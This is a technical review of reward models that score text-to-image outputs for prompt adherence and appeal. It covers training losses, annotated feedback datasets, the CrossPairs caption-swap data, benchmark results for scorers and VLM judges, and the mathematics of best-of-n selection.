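*MLLMs-Augmented Visual-Language Representation Learning* (2023) describes CLIP's loss as the average of two halves. The first trains the model to pick the right caption for each image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for each caption. BLIP softens the targets because another caption in the batch may also fit the image.

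For the matching loss, the network uses cross-attention to output a probability $p$ that the image and caption belong together. With $m = 1$ for a true pair and $m = 0$ for a false one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITM}} = -\,m\log p - (1-m)\log(1-p).$$

False pairs with high contrastive similarity are more likely to be used in this loss, which makes the task harder. But their captions come from other images in the same batch, so, like CLIP's mismatched captions, they seldom test binding. This may be one reason ImageReward did poorly on Winoground.

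The third loss trains the network to write the caption $w_1,\dots,w_K$ one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}, x).$$

Every token matters here, including colours and numbers that the network could often ignore when it only tells true pairs from false ones. *DLIP* (2023), which uses the same three tasks, adds the losses with equal weights.

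Each loss affects a different part of the backbone. The contrastive loss makes the separate image and text vectors comparable, which is useful for fast search. The matching loss trains the cross-attention layers that ImageReward later adapts to preferences. The caption decoder isn't used for scoring, but in BLIP it shares its cross-attention layers with the matching network, so the scorer keeps the effects of caption training on those layers.

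In *BLIP-2* (2023), a successor to BLIP, adding the captioning loss improved image-text retrieval, even though retrieval doesn't require generating text. This is evidence that sharing a network between objectives can help. The proposed explanation is that captioning forces the network to extract the visual features most relevant to the text.

BLIP retrieved captions less accurately when it used the same self-attention layers, which pass information between words, to judge captions and to write them. A network that judges a complete caption can use the words on both sides of each position, whereas one that writes a caption can use only the earlier words. When Li and colleagues shared all the text layers between the two functions, the model ranked the right caption first for 77.3% of images in a retrieval test. Giving each function its own self-attention layers raised this to 78.4%. Separating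 all the text layers gave 78.3%, with 361 million parameters instead of 252 million. Sharing the other layers therefore saved parameters without noticeably changing accuracy.

For prompt adherence, a good backbone can matter about as much as preference training. In *OmniQuality-R*, Lu, Guan and colleagues (2025) compared scorers with human alignment ratings on four datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.23 for CLIPScore, 0.33 for a score taken directly from BLIP, and 0.43 for ImageReward. The gain from CLIPScore to BLIP also reflects differences in pretraining data and architecture, so BLIP's extra losses don't explain all of it.

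### Marking which words and regions are wrong

Another approach is to ask people for more detail. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected annotations for about 18,000 images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. For each image, three annotators clicked on regions that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, marked the prompt words that the image misrepresented, and gave scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality. Annotation took around 3,000 hours, or about ten minutes per image. The resulting dataset, RichHF-18K, contains two heatmaps per image made by averaging the clicks, the average scores, and the misrepresented words chosen by majority vote.

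For the earlier picture of a white cat on a black chair, annotators following the guidelines would mark "black" and "white" in the prompt and click on both the cat and the chair.

Liang and colleagues trained one network to predict all of this. The image patches and the words of the prompt pass through shared self-attention layers, so each can influence how the network represents the other. Smaller output networks, called heads, then produce the heatmaps and scores. A text decoder rewrites the prompt and adds a suffix to every wrong word, as in "a black_0 cat on a white_0 chair, with no lamp". The loss has three parts:

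$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_h\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\big(H_g - \hat H_g\big)^2 + \lambda_s\,(s - \hat s)^2 - \lambda_w\sum_k \log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}, x, c).$$

$H_g$ is the annotators' heatmap at pixel $g$ of the image grid $G$, $s$ is their score, and $t_k$ is the $k$-th token of the marked prompt. Hats denote the network's predictions.

"Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation" compares two designs. The first has seven output heads, one for each heatmap, score and word sequence, which all use the same internal representation of the image and prompt. The second has three heads, one each for heatmaps, scores and words, and adds a short instruction, such as "implausibility heatmap", to the start of the prompt. The instruction lets the network adapt the representation to each task, but the model must run once for each output.

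| Output | Measure | Seven heads | Three prompted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score | Correlation | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Aesthetics score | Correlation | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Alignment score | Correlation | 0.487 | 0.474 |
| Overall score | Correlation | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Implausibility heatmap | Correlation | 0.425 | 0.556 |
| Misalignment heatmap | Correlation | 0.206 | 0.212 |
| Misrepresented words | F1 (precision and recall combined) | 43.3% | 43.9% |

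Prompting helped with plausibility and made little difference elsewhere. Separate heads did slightly better on alignment, but that could be chance, since there were only about 1,000 test images. The clearest sign of interference is on the implausibility heatmap, where the seven-head network did worse than a fine-tuned ResNet-50, which scored 0.506. ResNet-50 is an older image network that doesn't receive the prompt. Liang and colleagues suggest that one fixed representation couldn't serve all seven tasks well. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training any output on its own.

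For the same reason, the study doesn't show that predicting heatmaps and words makes the scores more accurate. The seven-head network has an alignment correlation of 0.487, compared with 0.398 for a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same scores, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

PickScore's correlation was only 0.01 with plausibility and 0.35 with alignment. A preference scorer may hardly register distorted hands and similar defects, but the low correlations may also come partly from the test. It pools images across prompts, whereas PickScore was trained only to compare images for the same prompt.

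Detailed outputs have uses that a single score doesn't. Liang and colleagues turned the predicted heatmaps into masks and had Muse redraw only the faulty regions. Muse is from a different family than the generators that produced the scorer's training images. Separately, they fine-tuned Muse on images with high predicted plausibility. Six people judged the fine-tuned version more plausible than the original in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%.

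The network's detailed predictions are least reliable for alignment. It found only about a third of the words that people had marked as wrong, and its misalignment heatmaps were much less accurate than its implausibility heatmaps. The annotation is part of the problem, because a missing object has no location in the image for an annotator to click.

### One scorer for images, videos and written answers

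Existing datasets can also supply the extra tasks. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) combined about 236,000 examples and fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. The resulting model, UnifiedReward, judges generated images, generated videos, and a model's written answers to questions about images or videos.

The scorer writes its judgement as text, either a rating or a sentence stating which of two outputs is better. All tasks can therefore use the same loss, the cross-entropy of the answer's tokens $a_1,\dots,a_K$ after the instruction and the material to judge, $q$:

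$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}, q).$$

EvalMuse contains 32,700 ratings of generated images, along with labels for whether each element of the prompt appears in the image.

Wang and colleagues compared the full scorer with versions trained on one task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, excluding ties for generated images and videos.

| What the scorer judges | Benchmark | One task | One task, more updates | All tasks |
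|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | VLRewardBench | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Answers about videos | ShareGPTVideo | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Generated images | GenAI-Bench | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated videos | VideoGen-RewardBench | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

The "more updates" column is a control in which the single-task scorers got as many training updates as the full one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the full scorer's advantage isn't merely due to more data or longer training. The control rules out longer training but not more data, because the extra updates repeated the same examples. The scorer for generated images saw only about 69,000 different examples, compared with 236,000 for the full scorer.

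Another of their experiments supports the conclusion better. Training on a mixture of 40,000 examples, 10,000 from each task, reached 58.1% on VLRewardBench. Training on 50,000 examples of answers about images, the task this benchmark tests, reached only 47.4%, despite using five times as much data from that task. For generated images, the mixture reached 62.1%, slightly below the 64.0% from training on 69,000 examples of that task alone.

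It is less clear why training on one task helps with another. Training only on answers about images raised accuracy on generated images from 53.2% to 61.8%, close to the 64.0% reached by training on generated images themselves. This could reflect better visual understanding, as Wang and colleagues believe, but the scorer may also have learned something simpler, such as how to make a comparison in the required format. The untrained model scored 29.6% on VLRewardBench, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. This suggests a systematic bias that almost any training on comparisons might reduce.

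A better backbone helped about as much as the additional tasks. Replacing LLaVA-OneVision with Qwen2.5-VL of the same nominal size raised accuracy from 70.9% to 76.0% on generated images and from 66.1% to 77.7% on VLRewardBench.

The benefit is also smaller when the scorer is used to improve a generator. Wang and colleagues used the scorer to choose preferred and rejected images, then trained the generator SDXL directly on those pairs. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.09. With a scorer trained only on generated images, the average rose to 1.04, which is four fifths of that improvement. These scores come from another reward model, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

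### Writing reasons before the score

A VLM can also write a critique before it gives a score, which makes the explanation an additional training task. If $z$ is the critique and $s$ is the score in text form, the supervised loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(z \mid x,c) - \log p(s \mid z,x,c).$$

The first part trains the model to write the critique, and the second trains it to give a score that fits both the critique and the image. UnifiedReward learns from written justifications when its source datasets include them. It takes about three seconds to judge with a brief rationale and one second without one. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effect of the justifications from that of the other data.

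OmniQuality-R trains one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to reason step by step when scoring technical quality (such as blur and noise), aesthetics and text-image alignment. To create the training examples, Lu and colleagues had a model write a plan listing what to check for the requested type of rating, then follow the plan step by step and give a rating. They removed the easiest and hardest cases and fine-tuned the scorer on 41,183 examples. They left the plan out of the input so that the scorer would learn to reason this way without being given one.

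The next stage uses reinforcement learning on the scorer itself. For each question, the scorer writes 16 answers, and training makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. The reward depends on the distance between the predicted score $\hat s$ and the human score $s^*$:

$$R = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat s - s^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.8 .$$

An error of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.93, an error of 0.8 gives 0.61, and an error of 1.6 gives 0.14. Some earlier methods gave a reward of 1 within a fixed margin and 0 outside it, so an answer just outside the margin got the same reward as one far outside it.

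Lu and colleagues tested these stages separately. On EvalMuse, which measures alignment, reinforcement learning with the simpler reward reached a correlation of 0.640. Fine-tuning on the reasoning examples before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.689, and switching to the smoother reward raised it further to 0.764. The change in reward had a larger effect than the reasoning examples, although the paper is mainly about reasoning.

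The OmniQuality-R paper does not compare joint training on the three kinds of quality with training on alignment alone. The nearest evidence is its comparison with LMM4LMM, which was trained on the full EvalMuse dataset. LMM4LMM had a slightly higher rank correlation on EvalMuse than OmniQuality-R (0.785 against 0.775), but OmniQuality-R had the higher correlation on EvalMi-50K, which neither was trained on (0.734 against 0.676). This is consistent with broader training transferring better, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the result to it.

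Joint training alone doesn't guarantee that a scorer will judge alignment well. Lu and colleagues trained another quality scorer, DeQA, on the same three kinds of data. Its average rank correlation for technical quality was 0.751, close to OmniQuality-R's 0.773, but for alignment it was only 0.374, compared with OmniQuality-R's 0.706.

A scorer that writes critiques may miss its own errors, because the same network writes the critique and then relies on it. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a simpler setting with BLIP, using one copy of the network to write captions for web images and another to filter out captions that didn't match. The filter rejected 25% of the captions when the two copies had separate parameters but only 8% when they shared them, and models trained on the data from the shared version did worse. They call this confirmation bias. The experiment doesn't show whether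 scorers that write critiques have the same bias, but this could be tested by, for example, giving a scorer a critique with a deliberate error in it.

### Choosing the weights

The effect of a loss weight depends on the size of the loss it multiplies. A squared error on scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, while the cross-entropy of a whole caption can easily be ten times that. A weight of 0.5 may therefore give one task hardly any influence and let another dominate. Developers usually have to find the weights by trial and error. Liang and colleagues tuned their training settings on 1,000 validation images but don't report the weights of their three losses, so other researchers can't tell how heavily the heatmaps were weighted relative to the scores.

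Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) published a full series of weights for a different kind of scorer, Probe-Select, in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. This small network uses a generator's internal activations after a fifth of the denoising steps to predict the score that an existing reward model, such as ImageReward, will give the finished image. Starting five images and completing only the most promising one takes $0.2 + 0.8/5$, or 36%, of the denoising steps needed to finish all five.

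The first of the probe's two losses teaches it to rank images. For a batch of $B$ images, let $y_i$ be the final score of image $i$, $\hat y_i$ the early prediction, and $S_i$ the set of images whose final score is lower than $y_i$ by more than a small margin. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\hat y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in S_i} e^{\hat y_j/\tau}} .$$

This raises the prediction for each image relative to those that turned out worse. Guo and colleagues warn that a probe trained only to predict scores often ignores the prompt. They therefore added a contrastive loss, in which the probe's internal vector $u_i$ has to match the vector $e_i$ of its own prompt better than those of the other prompts in the batch:

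$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\cos(u_i,e_j)/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} .$$

They varied $\lambda$ and kept the other settings fixed, with the generator FLUX.1-dev and ImageReward as the target:

| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
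| Rank correlation with the final ImageReward score | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

This is the largest clearly isolated benefit from an extra task among the scorers here. The part of the probe that predicts ImageReward also receives the prompt's vector as an input, so supplying the prompt was apparently not enough to make the network use it well. A weight of 1 might seem a natural default, but it would have given less than half of the improvement. Too high a weight hurts moderately, though even at 50 the probe was far better than without the extra loss.

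However, the probe predicts ImageReward's output rather than a human judgement, so a correlation of 0.99 means that it reproduces ImageReward almost perfectly, including its mistakes. Some of the gain may also come from recognising which prompts tend to get high scores, which doesn't help when choosing among images for one prompt. The probe does seem to help with that choice, though. On FLUX.1-dev, the image it picked out of five had an average ImageReward score of 1.79, compared with 0.92 for all five.

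When all tasks use the same loss, as in UnifiedReward, each task's share of the training examples acts as its weight. Wang and colleagues started with 10,000 examples per task, then kept generated videos at 10,000 and increased the other three tasks to 30,000 each. Accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, while accuracy on the other three tasks rose by between three and four points. Increasing generated videos to 30,000 as well raised their accuracy to 72.9% without reducing accuracy on the other tasks. A developer who adds large general datasets to a small set of alignment labels could see a similar small drop in alignment accuracy, and an average over all tasks would hide it.

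## How well reward models judge whether a prompt was followed

People's choices between images reflect appeal as well as correctness. To separate the two, Su and colleagues kept the image fixed and varied the prompt. For example, the scorer would rate a picture of a white cat on a black chair against both "a white cat on a black chair" and "a black cat on a white chair". It passes if the accurate description gets the higher score. Because the picture is the same both times, its style and finish can't decide the result.

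Su and colleagues built eight tests of this kind from existing datasets, covering positions, counts, and combinations of objects and attributes. Guessing gives 50% on all of them, including Winoground, because each item here has one image and two captions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Scorer | Human preferences (ImageReward test set) | Average of the eight tests | Winoground | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) |
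|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probability of "Yes" | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The first four scorers are close to chance in the last three columns. Their averages are higher mainly because some of the other tests are easy. ImageReward, for example, was right 96.1% of the time when the wrong caption mentioned an extra object or attribute.

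HPSv3 is better on average, but much worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM its developers trained on about 1.3 million preference pairs to make it. Its preference accuracy is about 10 points higher than the VLM's, but its Winoground accuracy is 16.5 points lower. On captions that swap attributes between objects, as in the cat example, the VLM scored 95.7% and HPSv3 scored 72.1%, below ImageReward's 83.9%.

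### Why preference pairs teach appeal

Suppose people prefer a sharp, correct image of "a black cat on a white chair" to a blurry one with the colours swapped. A reward model could make the same choice from sharpness alone. To learn about colours from ordinary pairs, it needs many examples in which the correct image isn't also the more attractive one.

Su and colleagues make this precise by splitting the score into two parts. Let $a(x)$ be the average score of image $x$ over many different prompts, and let $m(x,c)$ be the remainder for a particular prompt $c$:

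$$a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[r(x,c)\big], \qquad m(x,c) = r(x,c) - a(x).$$

The first part can reflect sharpness, lighting or style, but not whether the image fits one prompt better than another. For an ordinary preference pair, the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference

$$r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c) = \big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big].$$

Training can increase this difference through either bracket. If the scorer gives the preferred image a two-point advantage for appeal, the loss is only 0.13, even if the second bracket is zero.

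Now take one image with a correct caption $c_w$ and an incorrect caption $c_l$. The image-only part appears once with each sign and cancels:

$$r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l) = \big[a(x) + m(x,c_w)\big] - \big[a(x) + m(x,c_l)\big] = m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l).$$

A scorer that measured only appeal would give both members of every such pair the same score, so its loss would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It could reduce the loss only by making its score depend on the caption.

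The fixed-image test has a weakness that follows from the same algebra. An ordinary preference pair has two images for one prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels, and training leaves that part undetermined. A scorer might therefore rank images well for each prompt and still fail the test because it scores one of the two captions higher whatever the image. This wouldn't matter to a developer choosing among images for one prompt. Some of HPSv3's apparent loss could come from this effect, so tests with two images and one prompt are also needed.

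### Three remedies that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried to preserve the VLM's abilities by changing how they trained the scorer. They added a linear output layer to Qwen3-2B, a smaller VLM. Training on ImageReward's preference pairs raised preference accuracy from 55.3% to 66.3%, but average accuracy on the eight fixed-image tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%.

One remedy was to change fewer weights, either with low-rank adapters (LoRA) or by training only the last four layers of the language model instead of the last nine. This preserved slightly more visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy. Early checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the loss.

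Another remedy was to average the weights of the original and the fine-tuned VLM:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{tuned}} .$$

Preference accuracy was highest with no averaging ($\lambda = 1$). Visual accuracy at intermediate values was lower than a straight line between the endpoints would predict, and was especially poor when $\lambda$ was small.

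The third attempt kept the VLM's own output and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference in its probability of "Yes" for the two images. Visual accuracy fell only slightly, but preference accuracy was about two points lower than with the new output layer. The formula may be partly responsible, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, this scorer can never predict a preference with more than about 73% confidence. Training on the log-odds of "Yes" would remove that limit, so the approach may work better than this result suggests.

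Su and colleagues describe the pattern as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier abilities. The evidence also fits a less drastic explanation, that the VLM still represents colours and positions but the new output layer makes poor use of them. That would explain why the early checkpoints did badly and why keeping the original output helped. Koishigarina and colleagues found something similar in CLIP, whose vectors contain binding information that their cosine similarity doesn't reflect. Researchers could test whether the fine-tuned VLM still represents colours and positions by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activations. A developer who uses only the final score loses the earlier abilities under either explanation.

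### CrossPairs

Changing the data was the remedy that worked. Su and colleagues converted existing visual question datasets into CrossPairs, preference pairs with one image and two captions, without new images or human annotation.

| Source | Pairs | How the wrong caption differs |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, rendered geometric shapes | 8,750 | Attributes swapped between objects |
| SpatialSense, photographs | 9,712 | Relation reversed, such as left for right |
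| VSR, photographs | 6,664 | Relation reversed |
| TallyQA, photographs | 10,318 | Count wrong by one |
| ColorSwap, generated images | 2,000 | Colours swapped between objects |
| ImageReward's human preferences | 119,765 | Same prompt, two images |

CrossPairs make up 24% of the 157,209 training pairs, and all the pairs use the same loss. A scorer could take a shortcut on CrossPairs by learning which captions sound more likely without using the image. ColorSwap makes this hard because each of its two captions is correct for a different image. Ordinary preference pairs don't have this shortcut, which is another reason to mix them with CrossPairs.

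Adding CrossPairs raised the average on the visual tests from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost exactly the original VLM's level, and left preference accuracy at 66.3%. Accuracy on WhatsUp rose from 73.2% to 92.2%, but on another test of spatial relations it fell from 78.9% to 74.5%. Accuracy on Winoground reached 71.6%, still below the original VLM's 75.9%.

These tests have the same format as the new training data, so a gain on them could partly come from familiarity with the format. The alignment part of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) is a more independent test. It has two images for each prompt and covers objects, attributes, actions, positions and counts. CrossPairs raised accuracy on it from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on counting rose from 66.1% to 75.0%, and on actions, which none of the altered captions target, from 61.5% to 68.4%. Because the two images being compared share a prompt,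 the improvement doesn't come only from removing arbitrary differences between prompts.

Su and colleagues also trained a version on the same visual data in its original question-and-answer form, as an extra task alongside the preference loss. It averaged 82.2% on the visual tests and 65.2% on human preferences, so more than half of the visual gain came from the additional data and the rest from turning it into pairs.

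In best-of-$n$ selection, with $n = 50$ images per prompt from SD-Turbo, the new scorer's choices passed GenEval 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3's. With FLUX.1-schnell, the new scorer's choices passed 78.1% of the time, and those of the next best scorer, plain CLIP, passed 75.7%. CrossPairs contributed only modestly to these leads, since without them the same scorer did only slightly worse, and only for some combinations of generator and $n$.

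The difference was much larger in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations with a method called DiffusionNFT, using prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The GenEval score rose to 61.5% with the CrossPairs scorer, but fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with the version trained only on human preferences. A predictor of visual appeal gave both retrained generators the same average score, 6.42, so the better prompt adherence didn't measurably reduce appeal.

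This is good evidence that the training data matter, but the study is small. The scorer has a 2-billion-parameter backbone, and the reinforcement learning covers two generators. The sampling settings made the starting images unusually poor, which left more room for improvement. The CrossPairs-trained generator also came first on average on a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, but people didn't rate the results. Su and colleagues repeated the scorer training with another VLM, SmolVLM2, and recovered about 60% of the lost visual accuracy (69.4% without CrossPairs, 73.6% with them and 76.1% originally). They didn't use that scorer for reinforcement learning.

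### When richer images get lower scores

A low alignment score doesn't always mean that something is missing from the image. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add detail and style to 800 prompts, then generated images from the short and expanded versions with six generators. For all six, the expanded prompts had lower average scores from CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but a higher image-only aesthetic score. With SDXL, for example, the CLIP score fell from 0.367 to 0.338 and the aesthetic score rose from 6.45 to 6.86.

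Ba and colleagues explain the drop by comparing a CLIP score to a ratio of information:

$$\text{CLIP}(x,c) \approx \frac{I(x;c)}{\sqrt{I(c)\,\big[I(x;c) + I(x \mid c)\big]}} .$$

Here $I(x;c)$ is the information the image and prompt share, $I(c)$ is the information in the prompt, and $I(x \mid c)$ is what the image adds. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units. A plain image that shares 8 of these and adds 8 more scores $8/\sqrt{10 \times 16}$, or 0.63. A richer image that shares 9 and adds 27 scores $9/\sqrt{10 \times 36}$, or 0.47, although it covers more of the prompt. The formula is an analogy and isn't derived from how CLIP works, but it gives a plausible reason why a similarity score would penalise unrequested detail.

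Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on the user. Someone who types "a cat" may welcome an elaborate background, while someone who asks for a plain icon won't. Ba and colleagues treat the richer images as better and build this assumption into their reward. Their ICT (image-contained-text) scorer is trained on labels of $\min(\text{CLIP}(x,c)/\theta,\,1)$ for ordinary images, so similarity above the threshold $\theta$ doesn't raise the label further. Images from expanded prompts get the maximum label of 1. A second scorer, HP (high preference), scores the image alone, and the combined ICT-HP reward is the product of the two scores.

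ICT-HP's reported accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 79.0% for PickScore, is misleading. In two thirds of the comparisons, one image comes from an expanded prompt, and the test counts that image as better without a human judgment. ICT-HP got 100% of those comparisons right. On the pairs that people judged, ICT-HP scored 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%.

In the more informative user study, ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo trained on ICT-HP to the original model in 67.3% of comparisons, and to a version trained on PickScore in 71.4%. They also preferred a version trained on HP alone to the original in 70.9% of comparisons, even though HP never receives the prompt. The votes therefore support the claim that people like the richer images, but they are weak evidence about prompt adherence. The GenEval score barely changed, rising from 0.69 to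 0.70 after ICT-HP training.

### Results on newer benchmarks

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that small scorers such as PickScore judged alignment better than open-weight VLMs, while proprietary VLMs were generally the best judges. The first finding no longer holds for newer VLMs. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 text-to-image pairs from recent generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4. The labels record overall preference, although many of the prompts are demanding tests of content. The benchmark presented each pair to VLM judges in both orders because they often favour an image for its position.

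| Scorer or judge | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted as a judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted as a judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted as a judge | 74.4% |

HPSv3 scores 76.9% on its own test set but only 60.2% on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues suggest that trained scorers do poorly because they were trained on images from older generators. The benchmark is also harder than a random sample of pairs, because Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which almost all of nine VLMs agreed. They then dropped pairs that divided the human annotators, so human agreement on the remaining pairs, 95.3%, is higher than it would be on ordinary pairs.

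Explicit criteria help VLMs judge more accurately. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a VLM writes reasons for a few known human choices, discards those that don't reproduce the choice, and merges the rest into a rubric for later judgements. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.1% to 78.9% on the same text-to-image pairs. Smaller models can also do well if they learn to give reasons. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter scorer comes close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turning a large VLM into a scorer that outputs only a single number can make it less accurate. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), such a scorer built on a 32-billion-parameter VLM averaged 59.9% over the benchmark's four tasks, which also include image editing and reasoning. The same VLM averaged 64.6% when prompted as a judge.

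Even these figures probably overstate how accurately reward models judge images when used to train a generator. Reinforcement learning usually compares several images from the same generator, which differ less than images from two different ones. Gemini 3 Pro matched human judgments on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

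### Whether accuracy predicts the trained generator

Large differences in judge accuracy do seem to affect the quality of the resulting outputs. Hu and colleagues had seven VLM judges pick the best of eight outputs and found correlations above 0.8 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected outputs. They didn't include trained scorers or retrain a generator. Chen and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from several judges, and human rankings of the results broadly matched the benchmark rankings. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, three judges with accuracies of 62.7%, 74.7% and 78.9% raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.74, 0.78 and 0.80 respectively. The more accurate judges gave larger gains, although three judges are a small sample.

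When scorers have similar accuracy, accuracy is a poor guide to which one will train the better generator. The two versions of Su and colleagues' scorer both had 66.3% preference accuracy, but in reinforcement learning one raised the generator's GenEval score and the other lowered it. In Ba and colleagues' study, people preferred the generator trained with the scorer that was less accurate on human-judged pairs.

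A likely reason is that accuracy measures how many mistakes a scorer makes, but not whether they share a pattern. Errors unrelated to any feature of the images tend to average out over many training updates, whereas a scorer that consistently favours polished portraits over correct ones pushes the generator in the same direction at each update. Hong and colleagues observed a related effect, in which training on an object-detection reward improved object scores but not scores for colour and visual appeal.

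Reward models with similar test accuracy can have different effects when used to train a generator. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a scorer from the internal activations of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and trains it on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. On HPSv3's test set, DiT-Reward scores 77.6% and HPSv3 76.9%. Yang and colleagues used each scorer to train the same generator, with matched settings, and had GPT-5 rate the images at 18 points during training. The average overall rating was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the untrained generator. Training with DiT-Reward gave more realistic and detailed images, while training with HPSv3 gave images that followed the prompt somewhat better.

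## Selecting images by score and training through the scorer's gradient

Picking the highest-scoring of a few finished images can only favour overrated images that the generator already produces by chance, whereas training through the scorer's gradient can teach the generator to make new images that the scorer overrates.

### Picking the best of several images

In best-of-$n$ selection, the system generates $n$ images for a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Su and colleagues describe this as the simplest way to use a reward model at generation time. It works with any type of scorer and doesn't change the generator's weights, but the system must generate and score $n$ images every time a user wants one.

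The effect on the distribution of images is easy to calculate if no two images have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's images for the prompt that score below image $x$. The other $n-1$ candidates all score lower than $x$ with probability $u^{n-1}$, and $x$ could be any of the $n$ candidates, so selection multiplies its probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, the very best image becomes 16 times as likely. An image that beats 90% of the others becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and a median image becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the selected images gives the KL divergence from the original generator:

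$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_n \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

For $n = 16$ the bound is $2.7726 - 0.9375$, or about 1.84. It grows slowly with $n$, so going from 16 images to 64 quadruples the compute but raises the bound by only 1.34.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers often treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Always choosing the better output doubles its probability, so the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ is. The same limit applies to an image scorer that returns only "pass" or "fail" when half the images pass. If scores are finely graded and ties are rare, the formula is close to exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For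 Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a way that also covers continuous outputs such as images.

Best-of-16 can make an image at most 16 times as likely, even if the scorer badly overrates it. The KL-penalised objective has no such cap, because its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ keeps growing with the score.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected output beats a fresh sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for $n = 16$. A win here means a higher score from the same scorer, and people prefer the selected output less often. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to select the top three of 9, 25 or 64 images. Annotators preferred these to randomly selected images in 77.1% of comparisons, whereas the top three would have had the higher ImageReward score in roughly 90%.

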